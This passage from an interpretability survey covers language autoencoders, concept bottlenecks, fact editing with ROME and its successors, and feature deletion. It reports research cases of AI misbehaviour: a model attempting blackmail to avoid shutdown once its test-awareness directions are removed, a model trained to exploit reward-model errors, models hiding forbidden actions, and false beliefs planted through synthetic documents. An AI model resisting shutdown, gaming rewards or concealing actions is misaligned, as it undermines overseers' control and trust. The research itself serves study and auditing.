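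Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check individual claims in the descriptions against the original texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details, and most false claims were still related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several tokens in a row, so they read the descriptions for recurring themes and don't rely on single sentences.

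Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. As the reconstructions improved during training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same, while the descriptions got better at revealing facts such as a user's occupation. Some of these gains were small, with accuracy on one classification test rising only from 83% to 86% for the Opus 4.6 verbaliser. Better reconstruction therefore seems to make the descriptions more informative without making their details more reliable.

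### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem goes beyond occasional errors. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation does.

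The reconstructor consists of the same early layers that produced the activation. If a description quoted the original text in full, the reconstructor might therefore rebuild the activation, although the quotation would explain nothing about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that the texts are too long for the descriptions to quote in full. The verbaliser does sometimes quote whole sentences, however. The warm start also trains the verbaliser on summaries of what the model has read, which are not explanations of what the model will do next.

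Šekrst and Geld compare natural language autoencoders with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found a feature for Texas that seemed to lead to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have shown that their explanation was wrong. With a natural language autoencoder, a wrong explanation can still get a high score if it identifies the activation.

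Independent experiments can answer much of this objection, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues carried out several. In one, a calculation tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. The researchers also used a separate method, which traces how features affect an output, and found that the model had calculated its own answer early and given it more weight than the tool's.

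Šekrst and Geld accept that editing "reward" to "penalty" showed a causal link between the activation and the choice of number. But they question whether the activation contains the model's belief about rewards. It might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit might work much as a new sentence in the prompt would. To find a variable, whether the proposed name predicts what happens in new cases matters more than whether "belief" is the right word.

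That difference matters when judging whether a model is aware of being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a test for at least one of 50 sampled tokens in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model itself never mentioned one. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce such descriptions, and adding directions for evaluation awareness increased them. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that represented only a prompt's artificial style would change in the same way. An experiment could separate these possibilities by using artificial prompts that are clearly not tests and realistic ones that clearly are.

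Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find related evidence in another model, Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a fictional situation in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, then removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The variable therefore affects both what the model reports and what it does. It is less certain whether the variable should be called "this is a test" or "this is not real", because the removed directions included words for both.

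Some useful descriptions may come from information in the verbaliser's weights rather than from the activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a specially trained version of Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. That model had been trained on invented documents about a study of errors in the systems that score AI answers, and it exploited those errors. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. It may have named the study from that information instead of reading it from the activation. The clue is useful to an auditor either way, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular activation contains.

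### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to divide networks into understandable components and describe how they work together. In December 2026, the team said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had moved away from this original aim and now gave more weight to research that could improve the safety of AI systems within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

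This is partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been more manageable. Developers also have a growing practical need for such translations. They have often relied on a model's written reasoning to notice problems, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators of these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

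A description of an activation can help with such an investigation even if nobody can explain every component that produced it, as the Russian replies showed. Anthropic already uses such tools in the monitors for its production models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

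## Networks built around named concepts

The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders describe in words variables that a language model developed by itself. An engineer can also choose the words first and train a network to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with photographs of birds and X-rays of knees. Their networks score an image for each named concept, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs", and compute the answer from those scores alone. The concept labels determine which unit stands for which property, which the images alone cannot do.

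### From image to concepts to answer

If x is the image, the network's answer is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The first stage, g, is a deep image network that outputs one number per concept. The second stage, f, is much smaller and turns those numbers into an answer. Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the answer, but the finished network needs only the image.

For example, male scarlet tanagers and male northern cardinals are both red, but the tanager has black wings and the cardinal has a crest. Suppose f computes

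score = black wings − crest

and answers "tanager" if the score is positive and "cardinal" if it is negative. In one photograph, a tanager's ruffled head feathers look like a crest, and g outputs 0.8 for black wings and 0.9 for crest. The score is −0.1, so the network answers "cardinal". A birdwatcher who can see that there is no crest changes 0.9 to 0. The score rises to 0.8, and the answer changes to "tanager". This is an ordinary intervention, except that nobody had to search for the right direction first.

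Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways. Independent training teaches f from the true concept labels. Sequential training finishes g first and then teaches f from the scores that g produces. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

loss = error in the answer + λ × total error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The bird data had 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 concepts. The knee data had 36,369 X-rays and ten concepts, and the networks had to grade arthritis from 0 to 3.

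| Training | Bird species correct | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network without concept labels | 82.5% | 0.441 |

These small differences were encouraging in 2020, because earlier networks of this kind had been much less accurate than ordinary ones. The concept layer even reduced errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one type of scene in training and a different one in the test. The ordinary network was then wrong 63% of the time and the joint network 48%. The joint network probably did better because many species share each concept, which weakens the concept's link to any one background.

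They measured the gain from corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but accuracy rose little until several had been made. The independent networks benefited most. The joint bird network, the most accurate of the three without corrections, did not improve. On the knee data, a joint network trained with a very small λ became slightly worse when it received the true concepts.

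Correcting a concept score changes only the model's estimate. If swelling usually accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the swelling score can improve the diagnosis, but reducing the swelling would not cure the disease. The bottleneck therefore supports reasoning about what the model would answer, but not necessarily about what would happen in the knee.

### Leakage

Correcting a score to its true value can make the network's answer worse if the score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Crows and ravens both have black wings, so the true label for "black wings" is 1 for both and can't distinguish them. Suppose g outputs about 0.75 for crows and 0.95 for ravens. These scores all round to the correct label, but f can tell the species apart by checking whether the score exceeds 0.85. If a birdwatcher corrects a crow's 0.75 to 1, the network changes its answer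 from "crow" to "raven".

Researchers call this leakage. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, the true label carries 0 bits of information about the species and the score carries 1 bit. In general, a concept leaks information about the answer if

I(score; answer) > I(true label; answer),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A score can also leak information about other concepts, for instance if the number for wing colour reveals the colour of the beak.

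Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards g for anything that helps f. But leakage also occurs in sequential training, where g is trained without the answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues on handwritten digits, in which graded scores for only two concepts contained information about the answer that the true concept labels did not. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues used the bird and knee images again to examine which parts of an image influenced each score. They found that a network can predict a concept accurately while relying on features unrelated to it.

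Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some images therefore have labels for features that aren't visible in them. If a network correctly predicts the chest colour of a bird that is facing away, it must have inferred the colour from something else, perhaps by recognising the species first.

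Later tests check for leakage directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two such tests. One shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains the network, so any accuracy above guessing must come from information that the labels lack. The other gives the network the true value of every concept and checks whether accuracy drops, as it would if f had relied on something besides the concepts. A design that models how concepts depend on one another showed no leakage, but a "label-free" design, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by predicting the answer from the least relevant concepts. The network's scores for those concepts leak if they predict the answer better than the true labels do.

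A low leakage score does not prove that the concepts matter. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs using scores like those proposed in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), and the design with almost no leakage predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. High accuracy does not prove that the concepts matter either. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), several methods that add a concept layer to a trained network did only slightly better with meaningful concepts than with random ones.

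### What it costs to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is independent training, in which f learns only from labels of 0 and 1 and so cannot learn that 0.75 means "crow". On the bird data, this gave accuracy about four percentage points lower than joint training. Koh and colleagues also tried a milder change to the joint network, giving f probabilities instead of unrestricted scores. Corrections then worked better, but accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.6%.

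The loss of accuracy is much larger when the list of concepts is incomplete. A network without a concept for scales has to get that information some other way to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists are nearly always incomplete and that some leakage is therefore desirable. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independent network identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3%.

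Extra numbers can make corrections useless, because f may learn to ignore the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's solution is to add a second error term during training:

correction loss = average of −log p(right answer | image, all named concepts set to their true values).

The new term penalises the network if it answers wrongly after a full set of corrections. With this term, networks that had ignored corrections responded to them, and they could still use the unnamed numbers for information missing from the list of concepts. The network with 500 extra numbers also used the named concepts much as the independent network did. For a typical species, the two networks shared about 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts. Two independent networks shared 4.5, and the overlap without the new term was 2.0.

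In a further experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and applied the correction loss to them, with no reward for predicting the concepts. The neurons still came to track the concepts, averaging 81% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that training a network to respond properly when someone sets a variable may be enough to create the variable.

This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but it does not restore the full explanation that the bottleneck was meant to provide. The 26-point gap between the two bird networks roughly measures how much the better one gains from unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a network without leakage can't explain what its concepts omit either, and is also less accurate.

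### When a machine's variable matches a person's concept

Concept accuracy cannot show whether a score means what its name says, since the crow and raven scores were all correct after rounding. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, propose a causal test. They imagine changing the properties of the scene one at a time and watching the machine's variable M. For a property G, they compare two distributions:

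p(M | do(G = g)) and p(M | do(G = g, other properties = r)).

Here "do" means setting the property directly, regardless of what would normally determine it. If the two distributions are the same for every g and r, changing the other properties while G is fixed does not affect M, so M depends on G alone. In the crow example, G is wing colour. With the wings held at black, changing the other properties from a crow's to a raven's moves the score from 0.75 to 0.95, so the variable fails the test. Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage in general is a failure of this kind, and therefore a lack of disentanglement.

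The test uses interventions because correlations in the data can mislead. If black wings usually come with a black beak, a score for black wings that actually depends on the beak will look accurate on ordinary photographs. Changing only the beak would reveal this dependence. Such an edit is easy to make in rendered images but hard in photographs of real birds.

A variable that passes this test may still be hard to use. Suppose a network's size variable is 2 for small objects, 0 for medium ones and 1 for large ones. It depends only on size, but someone who raised it from 0 to 1 and then to 2 would not expect the object to go from medium to large to small. Marconato and colleagues therefore require a stricter condition than disentanglement, which they call alignment. They connect it to a game in which a person tries to transfer their own names to the machine's variables. In *The Standard Interpretable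 Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) rule out the scrambled sizes by requiring that any change that raises the person's score for a concept also raises the machine's, though not necessarily by the same amount.

In both accounts, the match depends on the particular person. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. The same variable in the same network can therefore be nameable for one user and not for another.

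### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Classifying bird species takes about a hundred concepts, but text can be about anything, and nobody can label a trillion tokens by hand. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) automated the work. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. They then trained a model that labelled passages containing over a trillion tokens. Their company, Guide Labs, used these labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that fills in blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right.

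The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output. The score for each possible token is an exact sum:

token score = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports about 100,000 discovered concepts, which are directions that the model learned without labels. The residual is whatever remains. Training randomly dropped the residual so that the model would learn to work without it. The final stages of training also limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 discovered concepts.

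Named and discovered concepts together supplied 85% of the contribution to token scores after the main training run and 88% after a further stage. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Because the percentages combine named and discovered concepts, the share that did not come from named concepts is more than 12% and could be much higher.

Steerling-8B performed about as well as ordinary models from 2023 and clearly worse than several from 2024 and 2025. These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

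| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the table can't be used to tell how much the concept layer hurts performance. Madsen and colleagues isolated this effect by training smaller models with and without the layer. The models with it performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow as computing power increased a thousandfold.

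It is less clear how much the names explain. The concept layer has only 4% of the parameters and comes after most of the transformer's computation. It can show that a prediction drew on a concept such as "genetics" without showing how the transformer reached that concept. An intermediate step, such as "spider" on the way to "8", might never appear in the concept layer. The labels also come from a model that tagged whole passages, so a concept's name describes the kind of text it occurs in, not necessarily what any single token contributes.

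Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining. Madsen and colleagues trained the model to respond to such edits by adding a concept's direction and rewarding tokens typical of that concept. The further training stage that included this work raised benchmark scores for expressing the chosen concept by 16% and for text quality by 9%. Because the training included these edits, the model's success shows that people can control it through the concepts, but is weaker evidence that it relies on them the same way when nobody intervenes. Suppressing a concept may also leave a copy of it elsewhere in the model. Training penalised overlap between the named part and the rest, and the further stage reduced this penalty by 19% but did not eliminate it.

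Barbiero and colleagues, who work outside Guide Labs, require that the concepts a user understands fully determine the model's output. A design like Steerling-8B's doesn't fully meet this standard, because two inputs with identical named concepts can lead to different tokens through the discovered concepts or the residual. Barbiero and colleagues argue that a model can meet the standard without losing accuracy, and report that language models built to their own constraints matched equivalent ordinary ones.

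### The case for variables that people can put into words

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued for years that networks should reason with variables of this kind. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Anirudh Goyal and Bengio start from a distinction between two kinds of human thinking. People recognise faces and keep their balance without being able to say how, but when they reason deliberately, they consider a few things at a time and can usually report them.

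Goyal and Bengio think this limit works because of how the world is structured. "If I drop the ball, it will fall" mentions very few things but is a reliable prediction. No similar rule connects three or four pixels. If the high-level variables are well chosen, each depends directly on only a few others, so a short statement can capture a real regularity. Such variables also make changes in the world simpler to describe. Switching off a lamp alters nearly every pixel in a video but only one variable in a description of the room, so a system that uses the description has less to relearn. They recommend designing networks that favour such variables but still learn them from data, and using language to help identify what the variables are.

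In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), Bengio and colleagues turned the idea into a plan for a safer type of AI. The system, Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Its hidden variables would be statements, each with a probability of being true. It would treat a sentence in the training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether the sentence is true.

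Suppose such a system gives a 20% probability to "the steel in this bridge has corroded". If the risk of failure is 30% with corrosion and 1% without it, the total risk is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8%. An engineer who inspects the steel and finds no corrosion can set the statement to false, which lowers the estimate to 1%. This is the same kind of correction as with the tanager's crest, but the variable is a full sentence.

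The main objection to building networks around named concepts is that any fixed vocabulary leaves out things the network needs. The bird networks with 22 concepts show how much can be lost. Even 33,000 concepts were not enough for Steerling-8B. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of others that the model learned without labels, including British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. People could name these after seeing them but had not thought to list them beforehand.

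Scientist AI is less exposed to this objection because sentences can combine familiar words in endless new ways. It still needs a network to estimate the probabilities, and much of the information that network uses about an X-ray or a face may not fit into a manageable number of sentences. Goyal and Bengio accept that much knowledge is intuitive in this way. The probabilities could also leak information, as concept scores do. Training them to match how often a statement is true would push the "black wings" scores of crows and ravens towards 1 and close that particular leak, but this works only for statements that somebody can check, and many of the hidden causes scientists care about are hard to check.

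Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude offer some support for both sides. Answering two-step questions depended on a few directions linked to words, but breaking lines at the right width did not seem to depend on them.

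## Editing a stored fact

A database of landmarks stores the Eiffel Tower's city as a single entry. One command changes it from Paris to Rome, and every query that reads the entry then gives an answer consistent with Rome, including queries about the country the tower stands in. A language model can answer the same questions without anyone having written an entry for the tower. Correcting a score in a concept bottleneck network fixes the answer for only one image. To change a language model's later answers as well, an engineer has to change its weights, which may number in the billions.

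### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the relevant weights with a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run the model normally and record every activation. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the codes for the tokens of "The Space Needle" and run it again. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
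3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the normal run.

The effect of that activation is

effect = P("Seattle" with noise and the activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the multilayer perceptrons had a much larger effect than the attention heads (6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that perceptrons in the middle layers look up the subject's properties once its name is complete, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

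### Adding a key and a value

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one of these perceptrons. The perceptron's last step multiplies a list of neuron activations, k, by a weight matrix W to produce an output v = Wk. ROME treats W as a store, in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that holds its properties. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome:

1. Choose a middle layer.
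2. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower", and average the neuron activations at the last token. This gives the key k′.
3. Search for a value v′ that makes the model predict "Rome" when it replaces the perceptron's output. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a".
4. Replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′).

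Here C = KKᵀ, where K is a table of keys. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k′ gives exactly v′, and of all the matrices that do this, Ŵ changes the values of the existing keys least, as measured by total squared error.

Some change to other keys is unavoidable. For any key k, the output moves by (v′ − Wk′) × s, where

s = (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′).

The Eiffel Tower's own key, k′, has s = 1, so it receives the full change. If k′ is (1, 0) and C weights all directions equally, a key of (0, 1) has s = 0 and keeps its old value, but a key of (0.6, 0.8) has s = 0.6 and receives 60% of the change. The edit could therefore also move the stored location of a landmark with a similar key part of the way to Rome.

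Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. They counted how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both for the original prompt and for paraphrases. For similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, they counted how often the true answer remained more probable than the new one.

| Model | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
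|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

These results were excellent for 2022, but the test is lenient. "Rome" only has to be more likely than "Paris", not the answer the model would write. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that the edit had found where the model stores the fact. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying storage, not as a practical way to maintain a model. It makes one edit at a time, and only in one direction. Changing where the model says the Space Needle is does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, whereas a database can search the same entry by landmark or by city.

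### Consequences that do not follow

If an edit gives Prince a new brother, the model should also list Prince as that brother's sibling and add the brother to the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of fact in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand, yet ROME and two other editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts.

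The edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", but much less often to the edit's logical consequences. GPT-J edited with ROME got 53.8% of these consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. The model had kept its old answer in only 20–27% of them, and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer or wrote something like "unknown". An edit can therefore disturb related facts even when it fails to update them correctly.

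In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edited models on questions that combine two to four facts, such as who is married to the British prime minister. After edits with ROME, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them. Before editing, it had correctly answered 40.5% of the same questions using the old facts, so the difficulty of the questions explains only part of the failure.

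ROME's design suggests why edits can fail on multi-step questions. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question doesn't mention the university, so the key the edit depends on may never occur in the edited layer. If the model writes out its steps, the university's name appears in the text and the edit can take effect. Accuracy rose when GPT-J wrote out its reasoning, but only to 19.9%.

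### Realistic questions and many edits

Edited models fail even on direct questions more often than early tests suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six methods to insert the right answers to questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly. On average, the edited model then answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, although earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. A slightly corrected version of ROME reached 58.5%.

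Much of the difference came from help that the earlier tests gave the model. They supplied the correct preceding words as it predicted each word of the answer, so one mistake could not lead to others. They also cut the answer off at the correct length. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success fell from 95% to 48%, or from 78% to 56% with instructions in the prompt. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Such a model has evidently acquired the name, so part of the drop reflects repetitive output rather than a missing fact, though the answer is still of little use.

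Many edits in a row did far more damage. After 1,000 edits, ROME's success rate was 0.1% in all three models tested, and the models had lost almost all their correct answers to unrelated questions. This is unsurprising given the formula for s, because each edit slightly changes the values of other keys, including those that earlier edits inserted, and the changes add up. In a smaller experiment with a related method, the first 20 edits initially worked well but got steadily worse as more were added.

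Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that ordinary fine-tuning had done badly in such comparisons partly because of the training procedure. Researchers had trained the model on each fact until it was learned and then moved on, so later facts could overwrite earlier ones. Going through the whole list repeatedly, as in normal training, raised success on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7% for one method on Llama 3 8B. With further improvements, fine-tuning handled 100,000 edits and beat the best specialised methods by an average of 34 percentage points.

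### Where a fact is and where to change it

ROME edits a middle layer because tracing found the largest average effects there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and compared the tracing results with how well the edits worked. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing finds that fact.

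Larger tracing effects at a layer did not predict more successful edits there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest effects outside the range of layers that ROME and its successor normally edit, yet edits to those facts still worked. On average, edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last.

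Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, with similar results. Tracing helped most, explaining an extra 3% of the variance, when the edit taught the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. If one layer adds a strong enough signal for "Rome" to the residual stream, it can then outweigh what other layers add in favour of "Paris". In a program, writing to the wrong address leaves the intended variable unchanged, whereas here an edit to almost any layer can change the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, and the old information may still be present elsewhere.

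Later work mostly supports this. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* tried 160 places in Llama 3 8B, and training almost any one of them was enough to insert new facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layers 12 and 20 with other wordings, whereas a database entry stays in the same place however the query is worded.

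*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), however, found that edits worked better in places with stronger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing effects and editing success were closely correlated across layers in one model (0.98) but much less so in another (0.33). Both papers averaged over many facts, as Meng and colleagues did, so tracing may point to a generally good region for editing without showing where any particular fact is.

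### Newer editors and a sentence in the prompt

The best methods of 2026 can make far more edits than ROME. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested its method, StableEdit, with up to 500,000 edits on one collection of facts and 2 million on another. At 500,000 edits, StableEdit beat the previous leading method on every reported measure in three models. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers to edit for different facts. In its examples, both early and recent edits still worked after 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, while rival methods often produced garbled text.

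Scores remain modest under realistic conditions. *EtCon* (2025) trains the new facts into a few weights, then uses reinforcement learning to make the model use them when it writes its own answers. It scored far higher than competing methods in most comparisons, but it averaged only 44–57% overall and 24–34% on leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

A much simpler alternative is to leave the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this with a sentence beginning "Imagine that". This approach handled the consequences of the new fact better than any of the editing methods, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA 7B. This makes sense because language models constantly have to combine information in the prompt with information stored in their weights, whereas ROME changes the response to one key.

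With thousands of new facts, a program has to pick out the relevant ones. Zhong and colleagues' system, MeLLo, keeps them in an external list. The model splits a question into steps and answers each one provisionally. The system then retrieves the closest fact, and the model changes its answer if the two conflict. When the list held only the edits for one question at a time, MeLLo with GPT-3.5 answered 52.1% of the invented multi-step questions correctly. When it held the edits for 3,000 questions, this fell to 30.9%, partly because finding the right fact is harder in a longer list. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a method that also retrieves facts for the prompt, and lowers the probability of the model's old answer as it writes. The method did better than existing methods for long series of edits on three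 benchmarks. Both systems have explicit entries that a person can read, correct or delete, but the entries are outside the network.

However, a model may not treat a fact in its prompt as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false fact: prompting, a newer relative of ROME called AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that presented the fact as true. The paper used 24 false facts, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. It tested the model on tasks that depended on each fact indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

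AlphaEdit did poorly on these tasks, while prompts and documents both worked well. When the experimenters told the model to question what it had learned, or had another model argue against it, the model usually gave up the facts it had been given in prompts. It kept most of those it had learned from documents, except for blatant falsehoods such as a new law of gravity. All 24 facts were false, so giving them up was arguably the right response, and the model might be more likely to keep a true correction given in a prompt. But the experiment suggests that changing the training data can spread a fact through a model in a way that a local edit does not. Correcting the data was also the likely remedy for Claude's unexpected replies in Russian.

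### Deleting gender from a classifier

Some repairs only have to stop a model from using information, without adding any. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training answer right by detecting gender. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

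To repair it without balanced training data, they used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features, then took four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy. Switching off thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so they used the approximation

   effect of switching off a feature ≈ −(its strength) × (change in the score per unit of strength),

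   with the second factor averaged over ten strengths between zero and the current one.
2. Inspect the features with the largest effects, looking at the texts that activate each one and the words it makes more likely. There were 67.
3. Set the features that seem irrelevant to the profession to zero. They chose 55, including some that promote words associated with women.
4. If necessary, train the classifier a little more on the original, unbalanced data.

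| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons deleted | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time, so the deletions removed nearly all of gender's influence. After repair and retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. This is strong evidence that the features' names were accurate enough to guide the deletions, because Marks and colleagues read the names to choose which features to delete and did not use the balanced labels.

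Deleting information is easier than changing the Eiffel Tower's stored location. Deletion doesn't require a new value that fits with the rest of the model's stored information, and the information to be deleted doesn't have to be in one place. A person could recognise most of the features that carried gender information in the classifier and remove them together, even though there was no single gender variable to switch off.

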